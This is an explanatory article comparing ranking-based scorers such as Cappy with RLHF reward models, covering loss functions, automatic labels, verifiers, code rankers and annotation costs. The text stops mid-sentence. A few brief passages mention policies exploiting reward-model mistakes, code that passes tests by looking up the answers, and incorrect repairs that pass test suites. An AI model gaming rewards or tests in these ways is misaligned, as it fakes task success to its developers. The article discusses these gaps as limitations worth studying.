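# Ranking-based scorers and RLHF reward models: training data cost, scope, and use in selection and training

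## What are ranking-based scorers and RLHF reward models?

A ranking-based scorer is a learned model that ranks candidate responses to the same prompt by quality. A reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns from people's judgments of which response is better, and developers use its scores to train another language model. Both usually take a prompt and a response and output one number.

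*Cappy* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives this prompt as an example of the tasks its scorer handles: "Put the concepts together to form a sentence: ski, mountain, skier." Suppose a language model writes four responses and a scorer gives each a number. The scores here are invented, as are all the responses except the top one.

| Candidate response | Score |
| --- | --- |
| A skier skis down the mountain. | 2 |
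| The skier carried one ski up the mountain. | 1 |
| Ski the mountain skier. | −1 |
| There was fresh snow this morning. | −2 |

A developer can use these scores in two ways. The first is best-of-N selection (here, N = 4), which means showing the user the highest-scoring response and discarding the other three. This doesn't change the language model, so the developer has to generate and score four new responses for the next prompt.

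The other use is to train the language model on the scores. The four scores average zero, so a typical reinforcement learning update makes the two responses above zero more likely and the two below zero less likely. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. After enough updates, the policy writes better responses on the first try, at least by the scorer's standard, and the developer can stop using the scorer. A model whose output is used for training in this way is called a reward provider.

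### The RLHF pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step version of RLHF that most later accounts start from. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which continued text but followed instructions unreliably, into InstructGPT.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This took about 13,000 training prompts.
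2. **Reward model.** For another set of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine model-written responses to each. A separate network learned to predict those rankings. It began as a fine-tuned GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers removed the last layer, which picks the next word, and trained the network to put out a single number instead.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The policy wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a standard algorithm called PPO adjusted the policy toward higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1.

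Step 3 needs no human labels, which is the purpose of having a reward model. People judge a limited number of responses once, and the model then scores as many new responses as the training run produces. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had already used the recipe before 2022 in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, where people chose between two summaries of a Reddit post at a time. The recipe is now only part of what developers do after pretraining. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides that work into instruction fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which covers tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. So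 a good deal of reinforcement learning on language models now runs without a reward model like InstructGPT's.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

The contractors in step 2 ranked the responses without scoring them, so the training procedure has to derive numerical scores from the rankings.

The usual way is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952 that also serves for ranking sports teams. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength *p*, and that item *i* beats item *j* with probability *p_i* / (*p_i* + *p_j*). Lambert derives the reward-model loss from this by writing each strength as *e* raised to a score *r*, which can be any number, positive or negative. The probability then depends only on the gap between the two scores:

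$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training looks for scores under which the choices people actually made were likely. For one preference comparison the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}})$$

The top two skier sentences have scores of 2 and 1, so their strengths are *e*² ≈ 7.39 and *e*¹ ≈ 2.72. The predicted probability that a person prefers the sentence with score 2 is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. If the person does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the person prefers the sentence about carrying one ski, which had a predicted probability of only 27%, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31.

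Either way, training then moves the two scores toward the order the person chose. The size of the adjustment is the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, so it is 0.27 when the model had the order right and 0.73 when it had the order wrong. A pair already in the right order with a wide gap hardly changes the scores.

The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same results as 2 and 1. The loss therefore doesn't determine the zero point of the scale. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. The zero point can also differ between prompts, because people compare responses only within a prompt. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, note that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry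 preferences unchanged. A score of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore weak evidence about which response is better.

A ranking of more than two responses can be split into pairs: four responses give six pairs, and nine give 36. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response appeared in several pairs. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a single training example gave much better accuracy on held-out comparisons. It also saved computation, because the reward model had to score each response only once, and each pair could then be compared by subtracting one score from the other.

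A reward model can also be trained on the whole ranking at once, using a loss based on the Plackett-Luce model. Lambert describes this model as the basis of the reward model for Starling, an early open chat model. Plackett-Luce treats a ranking as a series of picks, starting with the best of all four responses, then the best of the remaining three, and so on. With the skier scores, the picks have probabilities of about 0.70, 0.84 and 0.73, and multiplying them gives the full order in the table a probability of about 43%. With two responses there is only one pick, and the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

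### From search results to generated text

Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward modeling to learning to rank, a field that developed around search engines. A search engine typically uses a fast method to fetch a set of plausible documents, then a slower trained model to put them in order. The training labels come from paid raters who grade each document's relevance, or from logs of what users clicked. Search engineers were choosing between expensive ratings and cheap click data long before language model developers faced a similar choice.

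The same methods can rank pieces of generated text instead of documents. Machine translation researchers were doing this by the early 2000s. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) describes the two usual versions. In fixed reranking, a system produces N translations and keeps the one that scores highest on a single quality estimate. In tuned reranking, it scores each translation by a weighted sum of several estimates, with the weights chosen to do well on a validation set that has reference translations.

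Wan, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-Document Summarization via Discriminative Summary Reranking*, applied the idea to summaries. They first measured how much choosing among existing summaries could improve scores, using 34 sets of results from a 2004 summarization contest. The best set scored 9.18 on ROUGE-2, the percentage of two-word sequences in a human-written reference summary that also appear in the system's summary. Picking the best available summary for each group of news articles would have scored 11.76. Even the best system produced the single best summary for only 7 of the 50 groups.

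To address that gap, they generated 100 candidate summaries per group and trained a Ranking SVM, a method borrowed from search, to order them. The training order came from the candidates' ROUGE-2 scores against existing reference summaries, so it is an automatic label, meaning a quality label computed without a new human judgment. *SummaReranker* (2022) does much the same with a neural network. For each metric, it treats the candidate with the best value as a positive example and the others as negatives.

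### The contrast in the Cappy paper

Each of these rerankers served one task. Tan and colleagues wanted a single scorer for many tasks, Cappy, and they contrasted it with RLHF reward models. They consider reward models to be ranking models too, which learn from outputs that humans have ranked and act as "reward providers" for reinforcement learning. Cappy is "conceptually a ranking model" for many tasks, and because it doesn't need costly human annotation, they could pretrain it at large scale.

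Cappy is small, with at most 360 million parameters, but it trained on 160 million scored examples, with labels that came mostly from existing reference answers. By comparison, the 33,000 ranked prompts behind the InstructGPT reward model could have yielded at most about 1.2 million pairs, and only if contractors had ranked nine responses for every prompt.

Tan and colleagues limit their claims to well-defined language tasks, and they do not say that automatic labels are better than human feedback. For vaguer, more "human-like" instructions, they suggest that a future Cappy should use human feedback, which they call costly but high-quality.

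The contrast also conflates how a model was trained (on costly human labels) with how it is used (to provide rewards). Lambert lists two ordinary uses for a reward model: supplying the reward in RLHF, and reranking several responses to keep the best. Tan and colleagues used Cappy for the second. The form of Cappy's output doesn't rule out using it as a reward in RLHF, but that doesn't show it would make a good one.

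### Why the names mislead

The best-known reward model and the best-known ranking-based scorer were trained in the opposite way from what those terms suggest. The InstructGPT reward model learned only from rankings. Cappy, the ranking-based scorer, learned by regression. Each of its training examples contained one prompt, one response and a target number between 0 and 1, and training reduced the squared difference between the target and Cappy's output.

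In use, the difference disappears. Each model gives one response one number, and a ranking appears only when someone sorts the numbers.

The terms pointwise, pairwise and listwise are more confusing because different fields use them differently. In the search literature, they mostly describe the training loss. RankNet, a method Microsoft researchers developed in 2005, counts as pairwise because its loss compares two documents, even though it scores each document separately. The InstructGPT reward model is also pairwise by that convention. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) call the same reward model pointwise in *LLM-BLENDER* because it scores one response at a time.

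PairRanker takes in a prompt and two responses together and decides which response is better. Its training labels are automatic, and most of them mark as better whichever response is closer to a reference answer by standard similarity metrics. Its developers built it to choose among the outputs of eleven language models, and they argue that the differences between good responses can be too fine to catch without a direct comparison.

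*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates that loss and form are separate. It describes how Meta trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained two preference models on its annotators' comparisons, starting both from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The "pointwise" model scores each response alone and uses the Bradley-Terry loss given above. The "pairwise" model takes in both responses and outputs a verdict. Meta used the pointwise model's scores to guide reinforcement learning. It computed win rates with both models for evaluation, partly to make it harder for a policy to pass by exploiting one model's mistakes.

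The format of the labels also does not determine which loss a developer uses. Lee and colleagues point out that developers who already have a numerical rating for every response often convert the ratings into pairs and train on those. Using a Bradley-Terry loss does not mean that humans supplied the labels, either. A developer can pair correct solutions to mathematics problems with incorrect ones and train on those pairs, and Lambert would still class the result as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

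The terms pointwise, pairwise and listwise seem best defined by how many responses the model receives at once when it judges: one, two, or the whole set. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, similarly distinguishes pointwise from pairwise models by their output, which is either a score for one response or the preferred one of two.

Listwise models, such as the reranker in *A Decoding Algorithm for Length-Control Summarization Based on Directed Acyclic Transformers* (2025), are rarer. This reranker encodes each candidate summary separately, then lets the words of all the candidates interact in a further layer, and outputs a single probability distribution over the whole set. Its training target is the candidate that shares the most words with the reference summary.

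The forms differ in how many model runs they need. According to *RewardAnything* (2025), ranking *n* responses takes *n* scoring runs pointwise, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons pairwise, and one run listwise. For the four skier sentences, that means four, six and one. PairRanker needs twelve by default because it runs every pair in both orders, since swapping the two responses can change the result. Jiang and colleagues also offer a shortcut for finding only the winner. It compares the best response so far with the next one, which takes three comparisons for four responses.

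A developer can choose independently where the labels come from and whether the model scores a response alone or compares it with others.

| Label source | One response at a time | Several responses together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | InstructGPT's reward model, from Ouyang and colleagues | The pairwise preference model of Nie and colleagues |
| Automatic | Cappy, from Tan and colleagues | PairRanker, from Jiang and colleagues |

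The line between the rows is blurrier than the one between the columns. Automatic labels often lean on reference answers that somebody once wrote. And some signals fit neither row well: Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or carry on the conversation, which is human feedback that nobody was hired to give. (They found it noisy, and kept the human comparisons as their main reward.)

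Cappy and the InstructGPT reward model are in the same column of the table. Neither compares responses, so that can't explain why one might be cheaper, broader or safer to train against. The difference could come from the labels, or from something outside the table, such as the model's size, the tasks it was trained on or how its scores were used. The following sections cover the reported differences between scorers and reward models, and consider which of the table's two axes, if either, explains each one.

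## How can a scorer learn to rank responses without new human judgments?

A program can compute the scorer's training labels if it has suitable data. Cappy's labels came from a large collection of answers that people had written or chosen for other purposes.

### Cappy's training data

Tan and colleagues began with the 39 existing datasets that other researchers had used to train T0, a language model for many kinds of task. The datasets cover question answering, sentiment analysis, summarization and other tasks, with at most 500,000 examples from each. Templates turn every example into an instruction and a reference answer, such as the skier prompt and "Skier skis down the mountain."

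Data like this contains only good answers. A scorer could fit it perfectly by giving every response a 1, so Tan and colleagues had to add worse responses with lower scores. Their training set has three parts:

1. Each instruction with its reference answer, scored 1.
2. Each instruction with mismatched answers, scored 0. In classification tasks these are the wrong options. If the question is whether a reviewer would recommend a product and the right answer is "Yes", then "No" gets 0. In tasks with free-form answers, the mismatched answer is the reference answer to some other example in the same dataset.
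3. Responses sampled from two language models, BART0 and a 3-billion-parameter T0, scored between 0 and 1. Each model wrote two responses to every free-form instruction, and a program scored them by their Rouge-L similarity to the reference answer.

Together these make up Cappy's 160 million examples, and nobody had to read the sampled responses.

Cappy consists of RoBERTa, a 2019 model that encodes text but doesn't generate it, and a regression head, which is a single layer that turns RoBERTa's representation of the instruction and response into one number. If a sampled response has a label of 0.6 and Cappy outputs 0.9, the squared-error loss is 0.3², or 0.09.

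### What Rouge-L rewards

Rouge-L starts from the longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts, which is the longest list of words that appear in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. "Skier skis down the mountain" and "The skier climbs the mountain" share "skier", "the" and "mountain", so the LCS has three words. Dividing three by the length of the response gives a precision, dividing it by the length of the reference gives a recall, and the usual score is the harmonic mean of the two:

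$$\text{Rouge-L} = \frac{2 \times \text{LCS}}{\text{words in response} + \text{words in reference}}$$

Both sentences have five words, so the score is 6/10. Here are some more responses to the skier prompt, all scored against the same reference:

| Response | LCS | Rouge-L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A skier skis down the mountain. | 5 | 0.91 |
| The skier climbs the mountain. | 3 | 0.60 |
| The skier carried one ski up the mountain. | 3 | 0.46 |
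| Ski the mountain skier. | 2 | 0.44 |
| On her skis, a skier descends a mountain. | 2 | 0.31 |
| A person is skiing downhill. | 0 | 0.00 |

The top score is sensible, but the rest of the order is hard to defend. A sentence about a skier going up the mountain scores 0.60, while a good sentence about a skier descending it scores lower than the ungrammatical "Ski the mountain skier." The sentence about skiing downhill means nearly the same as the reference but scores 0, though it would score 0.2 with a program that strips word endings so that "skiing" matches "skis". The low score is partly fair because the sentence doesn't follow the instruction to use the three given words, but a zero for it in a summary would be a mistake.

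The score can also give small words too much weight. Tan and colleagues later tested Cappy on a task whose questions sometimes lack the information needed to answer them, in which case the reference is "I do not know". Against that reference, "I do know" scores 0.86 and "I don't know" scores at most 0.57.

Training should average out some of this noise. Cappy scores a response without access to the reference, so at best it can predict the response's average overlap with the references that such an instruction tends to have. An unlucky choice of words in one reference has little effect on that average, but a consistent bias remains. If references are short, a correct answer with a long explanation always scores low. For example, a 25-word response that contains all five words of the skier reference in order gets only 0.33. A scorer trained on such labels will tend to give higher scores to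 responses with typical wording and length.

Tan and colleagues defend Rouge-L as a common measure that has agreed well with human evaluation across many tasks, though they also list it among Cappy's limitations. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) later provided some support for their defense. It tested how often simple metrics agreed with users on 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two chatbot responses. Most of the work used BLEU, which counts shared runs of one to four words. With five references per prompt, all from language models, BLEU scored the preferred response higher 74.2% of the time. Two strong reward models reached 76.7% and 77.6% (elsewhere the paper gives 75.6% for the better one), and always choosing the longer response reached 65.1%. With a single good reference, Rouge-L did about as well as BLEU.

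That gap is surprisingly small for a metric that only matches words, but the result depended on the references. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave more than 72% agreement, while one from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9%, which is worse than choosing the longer response. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, probably because people can write the same expression in many ways.

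When the reference is a single word or number, Rouge-L is an exact-match check. For "348 + 227 =", the answer 575 gets 1 and every other number gets 0, so the labels are correct. Yet simple arithmetic is one of three tasks on which Cappy selected clearly worse answers than the language model did using its own probabilities. Better labels wouldn't have fixed this, which Tan and colleagues attribute to Cappy lacking abilities, such as arithmetic, that it could hardly acquire from one task's training data.

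### Does the scale of the pretraining matter?

The Cappy paper argues for automatic labels because they allow large-scale pretraining. Tan and colleagues ran a relevant ablation, a test that removes one part of a method at a time.

They used 45 text-generation tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of tasks meant to be hard for language models. Each task had its own training data, with a median of 876 examples. For each task, they built a training set with the same three parts as before and fine-tuned Cappy on it. Cappy then chose among 17 responses from FLAN-T5, a family of language models. The figures below are the average Rouge-L of the chosen responses for two sizes of FLAN-T5.

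| How the response was chosen | FLAN-T5-XL | FLAN-T5-XXL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cappy, full method | 33.38 | 36.56 |
| Cappy without pretraining | 32.03 | 35.01 |
| Cappy without sampled responses in the task's training set | 28.66 | 32.88 |
| FLAN-T5's own probabilities, no scorer | 28.47 | 32.02 |

Removing the pretraining, so that each task starts from plain RoBERTa, lowers performance by 1.35 to 1.55 points. Removing the sampled responses lowers it by 3.67 to 4.72 points and leaves Cappy barely better than using no scorer.

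A plausible reason for the second result is that a mismatched answer usually has nothing to do with the instruction, so a scorer can learn to reject it by checking whether it is on topic. The 17 responses from FLAN-T5 are presumably almost all on topic. To tell them apart, the scorer needs training on similar responses, with labels that separate the better from the worse. Cappy's pretraining on 160 million examples, including sampled responses from other models and tasks, didn't make up for the lack of this training.

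Without any pretraining, Cappy keeps roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of its advantage over FLAN-T5's own choices, which weakens the claim about scale. On these tasks, automatic labels helped mainly by letting the researchers label a particular model's responses to a particular task, which takes far fewer than 160 million examples. Tan and colleagues' published code builds about 100,000 examples for each task, repeating some when there aren't enough.

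However, the ablation covers only tasks with training data. Without such data, Cappy can't be fine-tuned, so its performance (on 11 unseen classification tasks, for example) depends entirely on pretraining. The ablation also uses Rouge-L both to label the training data and to measure the results, so it is good evidence that the fine-tuned Cappy can predict Rouge-L but weaker evidence that a person would like its choices.

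### Checking the final answer

For questions with one definite answer, a program can look for the answer and ignore the rest of the text, which is less crude than using Rouge-L. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI used this method in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They fine-tuned a language model on 7,500 grade-school math problems with written solutions, sampled 100 solutions to each problem from it, and labeled each sample by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the probability that a solution is correct.

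The sampled solutions must include both right and wrong ones for the scorer to learn to tell them apart. Cobbe and colleagues stopped fine-tuning the first model after two passes through the data because further training made its solutions too similar.

These labels depend only on the last line of a solution. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares the 96 cookies equally among 16 people, so each person gets six. A solution that adds four and two and ignores the 16 people also gets six, and the program marks it correct. Right-or-wrong labels also can't rank two correct solutions by clarity.

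Rule-based checkers more often reject correct answers than accept wrong ones. A program that compares written answers can treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different numbers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers marked an average of 14% of correct mathematical responses as wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit in which four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers. On general-science questions, rule-based checkers recognized only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

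Marking correct solutions wrong because of unusual formatting is worse for a ranker than random noise, because the ranker may learn to prefer a format. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) trains a ranker that reads a language model's internal activations instead of its text, using that model's own solutions to math problems. A rule-based program labeled about 255,000 solutions. To avoid formatting errors, a language model with access to the correct answers then reviewed the solutions that the program hadn't accepted. The review changed 7,650 labels from wrong to right and only 138 from right to wrong.

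Using a language model for all the checking would be riskier. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones.

Li and Zhu's results also fit the Cappy ablation, since a small set of labels for the right task was already useful. Trained on 64 solutions to each of 25 grade-school problems, their ranker chose a correct solution from eight candidates 83.4% of the time, compared with 86.2% when trained on 500 problems. However, Cobbe and colleagues found that a verifier trained on a small set didn't help, probably because it memorized the answers.

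The same kind of check works for some tasks outside mathematics. In *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer for tool calls, the structured commands a language model sends to other software. They took existing datasets that list the correct call for each request, had 11 open models attempt the requests, and kept the attempts that differed from the correct call. Each training pair ranks the correct call above a failed attempt. They built a test set the same way, and many of the errors in it are small, such as a player count of five where the user asked for six. Errors like these would barely change a text-overlap score. Because the better call always comes from the dataset and the worse one always comes from a model, a scorer could partly learn to recognize the source. Cobbe and colleagues avoided this problem because their correct and incorrect solutions came from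 the same model.

### Running tests

A programming task can have many correct solutions, so comparing a program with one reference solution is of little use. A developer can instead run the program on unit tests, each of which pairs an input with the output the program should produce. In *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers*, Inala, Wang and colleagues (2022) sampled 100 programs for each task in a dataset and ran them on the unit tests that came with the task. Their ranker, CodeRanker, learned to predict the outcome from the task description and the code alone.

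A model that predicts test results is useful because users often have no tests or have code that won't run yet, and running a language model's code can be dangerous. With CodeRanker, researchers run code only when making the training data.

Execution also gives more detail than a right-or-wrong label. When a program fails, the error message shows whether it crashed, on which line and why, or how its output differed from the expected one. Inala and colleagues trained versions of CodeRanker to predict these details too, and these versions ranked programs better than one trained only on right-or-wrong labels.

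Tests check a program's behavior only on the inputs they contain. One task in the dataset is to find the next perfect square after a given number, and the paper shows tests for 6, 36, 0 and −5. A program that looked up those four answers would pass. The reference solution returns False for −5 where the test expects 0, and it passes only because Python treats the two as equal. Passing tests is also no evidence that code is readable or easy to maintain.

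Test-based labels tend to err by accepting wrong programs, whereas answer checkers tend to err by rejecting right answers. Gupta and Joshi report that an 80-fold expansion of the tests in HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, lowered measured success rates by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an attacker with several attempts found a known-incorrect repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks. A model that isn't searching for such gaps in the tests would presumably hit them less often.

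### Recorded votes

A reply in a casual conversation has no answer key or tests to check it against. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead used reactions that people had already left online. They trained their ranker, DialogRPT, on Reddit comments from 2011 and 2012 to predict how many direct replies a comment gets, how long a conversation follows, and its upvotes minus its downvotes.

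Raw counts are a poor guide to quality. An early comment collects more votes than a later one, and a dull comment in a popular thread can beat an interesting one that few people see. Gao and colleagues therefore compared only replies to the same comment, posted within an hour of each other, and kept only pairs with a large enough difference in feedback, which left about 88 million. The rest of their 133 million training pairs matched a human comment with a random or machine-written one, to train a separate model to recognize human replies.

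DialogRPT's predictions often match familiar patterns on real forums. Among replies to "I love NLP!", "Me too!" scores lowest on all three measures. A request for a good review paper scores highest for direct replies, and a link to a free textbook scores highest for votes.

To see how Reddit feedback relates to what people want from a chatbot, Gao and colleagues had five judges compare each of 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies. The best weighted combination of the three feedback scores matched the judges 62.9% of the time, and adding the human-likeness score raised that to 79.2%. In the combination that fit best, the weight on direct replies was negative, so when the other two measures were equal, the judges preferred the reply that would draw fewer responses on Reddit. Votes carry information about taste that an answer key can't provide, but a comment that does well on a forum may not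 be a good reply in conversation, and upvotes don't show whether it is true.

Reddit votes, like the thumbs-up from Meta's users, are only loosely automatic labels. The 5,000 judgments from the hired judges were new, although only a few weights depended on them.

### The human work behind automatic labels

All of these scorers started from material that people produced. The table lists that material for each scorer, along with the examples that a program could label with it.

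| Scorer | What people had already supplied | Examples labeled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cappy | Answers in 39 datasets | 160 million |
| The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues | 7,500 math problems with solutions | 750,000 |
| CodeRanker | Programming problems with unit tests | 390,000, from one of four code models |
| ToolRM | Requests with correct tool calls | 180,000 |
| DialogRPT | Reddit replies and votes | 88 million pairs |

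The main objection to calling such labels cheap is that they reuse existing material, and somebody paid for much of the human work that went into it. Cobbe and colleagues, for instance, had human workers write every problem and then checked the workers' answers against each other. Tan and colleagues write that Cappy doesn't rely on expensive human annotation, which is true of the labels they added but not of the underlying datasets.

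A reference answer can label responses that didn't exist when its author wrote it, so reusing it seems to add no human work per new comparison. Cobbe and colleagues could have sampled 1,000 solutions to each problem instead of 100 without asking anyone to do more work. A human preference comparison, however, applies only to the two responses the person saw. If the developer samples a third, either someone has to judge it or a reward model has to estimate how the person would have judged it.

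 The limit is that it applies only to tasks that already have references.

A new task needs reference answers, and Chang and colleagues note that good ones for complex, open-ended requests can cost more than preference comparisons. To avoid this cost, they let strong language models write the references. In the pool of 50,000 prompts from which they drew their training data, people wrote 45.2% of the references, and models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. Developers trained ChatGPT with human feedback, so the references it writes still depend indirectly on human judgment. Material written by models can also be faulty. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the software tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the correct repair.

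Reusing an answer key also repeats its mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, about 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval are wrong. If the answer key to a math problem is wrong, the program rejects every correct solution among the 100 samples and accepts any that match the key's wrong answer. Sampling another 900 solutions only adds more labels with the same error.

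## What does human preference data cost, and can reward models do without it?

To collect human judgments of which of two responses is better, a developer has to choose annotators, write instructions for them, check their labels and decide what to do when they disagree. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats these as four separate design decisions, and all of them can affect the price of the data.

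### How annotators make a comparison

The instructions for labelers usually break quality into parts. Labelers comparing two summaries of the same Reddit post, for example, might read definitions of coherence, accuracy and coverage, then choose which summary is better overall.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe an unusually strict annotation procedure they used for a family of open reward models. Annotators saw the conversation, the two responses and a language model's notes on the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good response to that prompt should contain. They had to use a search engine for factual questions and have a language model run any code. They could ask language models for help but had to make the final decision themselves, and they discarded pairs they couldn't decide.

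The strictness made a large difference, and the cheapest kind of human label may be worth very little. Liu and colleagues started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a group of benchmarks and had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs. When annotators saw only the conversation and the responses, their labels added 0.4 points, which may be noise. Adding the notes raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure raised it to 3.2.

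Developers check labels mainly by comparing them with labels of their own, or by giving the same pair to several annotators and measuring how often they agree. Agreement is often low. Labels chosen at random would agree 50% of the time, while *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) cites a rate of 73% to 77% for the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) cites 63% for Anthropic's comparisons of helpful chatbot responses.

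Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each annotator independently finds it with probability *p*. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

At 75% agreement, *p* is about 0.85, so about 15% of single labels are wrong. Taking the majority of three labels cuts the error rate to about 6% but costs three times as much. At 63% agreement, about a quarter of single labels are wrong, and the majority of three is still wrong about 15% of the time. These figures assume that each comparison has a right answer, which is doubtful for matters of taste. In those cases, collecting more labels shows how much people disagree but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

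### How large the datasets are

Published counts vary because researchers use different releases and subsets. The figures below come from Lee, Phatale and colleagues for the summaries, Banerjee and colleagues for the Stanford data, and *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) for the rest.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Who compared the responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Reddit summaries | 92,000 | Hired annotators |
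| Anthropic's helpful and harmless responses | 112,000 | Hired annotators |
| Nvidia's HelpSteer3 | 38,000 | Annotators with written guidelines |
| Arena Human Preference | 84,000 | Visitors to Chatbot Arena |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 385,000 | Reddit voters |

All of these are far smaller than Cappy's 160 million examples. The largest of them is the only one that takes its preferences from Reddit scores. A comment counts as better if it scored higher than an earlier comment on the same post. Banerjee and colleagues trained three language models on this data, and all three got worse. Lee, Phatale and colleagues also tried it and found no meaningful improvement after correcting for response length.

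### What a label costs

The cost of labeling is a product of three numbers:

$$\text{cost} = \text{comparisons} \times \text{labels per comparison} \times \text{price per label}$$

In 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimated the cost of labeling which of two summaries of a post is better. Google Cloud charged about $0.11 per 50 words for human annotation at the time, and a post with two summaries averages 304 words, so a human label would cost $0.67. They based the cost of an AI label on GPT-4's price. The model would read about 830 tokens (word fragments) and write 61 for each judgment, and judging the summaries twice, once in each order, would cost about $0.06.

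Labeling each of the 92,000 comparisons once would cost $61,640 with people and $5,520 with GPT-4. Three human labels per comparison would cost about $185,000. These figures use 2023 prices and exclude the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI labeling.

Newer estimates are hard to compare because the tasks differ. Liu and colleagues' range covers pairs that took an annotator from ten seconds to five minutes. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives prices for labeling single TikTok comments as hate speech or not, which takes much less reading. Banerjee and colleagues derive their price for human data from a 2022 project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses from a chatbot, so that price probably overstates the cost of a simple comparison.

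| Estimate | Human label | AI label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023 prices | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | $0.10 to $0.70 | not measured |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, 2026 | $0.083 | $0.001 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, 2026 | $1.30 | $0.01 to $0.02 |

Prices for human labels show no clear trend, while AI labels have become much cheaper. The AI price from Banerjee and colleagues even includes writing the conversation and both responses and judging the pair 32 times. One judgment of two summaries cost them about $0.0006, roughly a fiftieth of what a GPT-4 judgment would have cost in 2023.

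Collecting human labels also takes time. Liu and colleagues had fewer than 20 annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months. At that rate, 92,000 comparisons would take 31 to 46 weeks.

### Why developers pay more than once

Unlike an answer key, human comparisons go out of date as the policy changes. Developers usually train the reward model on responses from the initial policy, and the policy's responses look less and less like those as training continues. Lee, Phatale and colleagues call such a reward model "stale". One remedy is to periodically collect comparisons of the latest policy's responses and train a new reward model on them. Five rounds of 20,000 comparisons cost about as much as one round of 100,000, but the developer has to wait for the annotators five times.

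A new domain also needs new comparisons, since choices between summaries are weak evidence about what makes good code. The price per label can rise too, because some pairs need a specialist to judge them. Liu and colleagues found such pairs and had language models with search tools judge them, because they weren't paying for experts. Disagreement among labelers raises the number of labels needed per comparison, which is the remaining number in the formula.

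### Labels from a language model

Reward models can be trained without this cost, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't require the labels to come from people. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model provides the labels instead.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared RLAIF with RLHF on summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They took existing human datasets and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, label the same pairs again. Google had tuned this model to follow instructions but hadn't trained it with reinforcement learning, so its choices didn't come from an earlier round of RLHF. For summaries, the labeling worked like this:

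1. The model reads the instructions, the post and both summaries, and explains which summary is better.
2. It reads its own explanation and answers "1" or "2". The researchers record the probability of each answer.
3. It repeats the process with the summaries in the opposite order, and the researchers average the results.

The last step is there because language models often favor one position over the other. PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times for 18% of the pairs, and the smallest PaLM 2 model did so for 56%.

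The result is a soft label. If the two runs give a summary probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, its label is 0.7. Writing *d* for its score minus the other summary's score, the loss becomes

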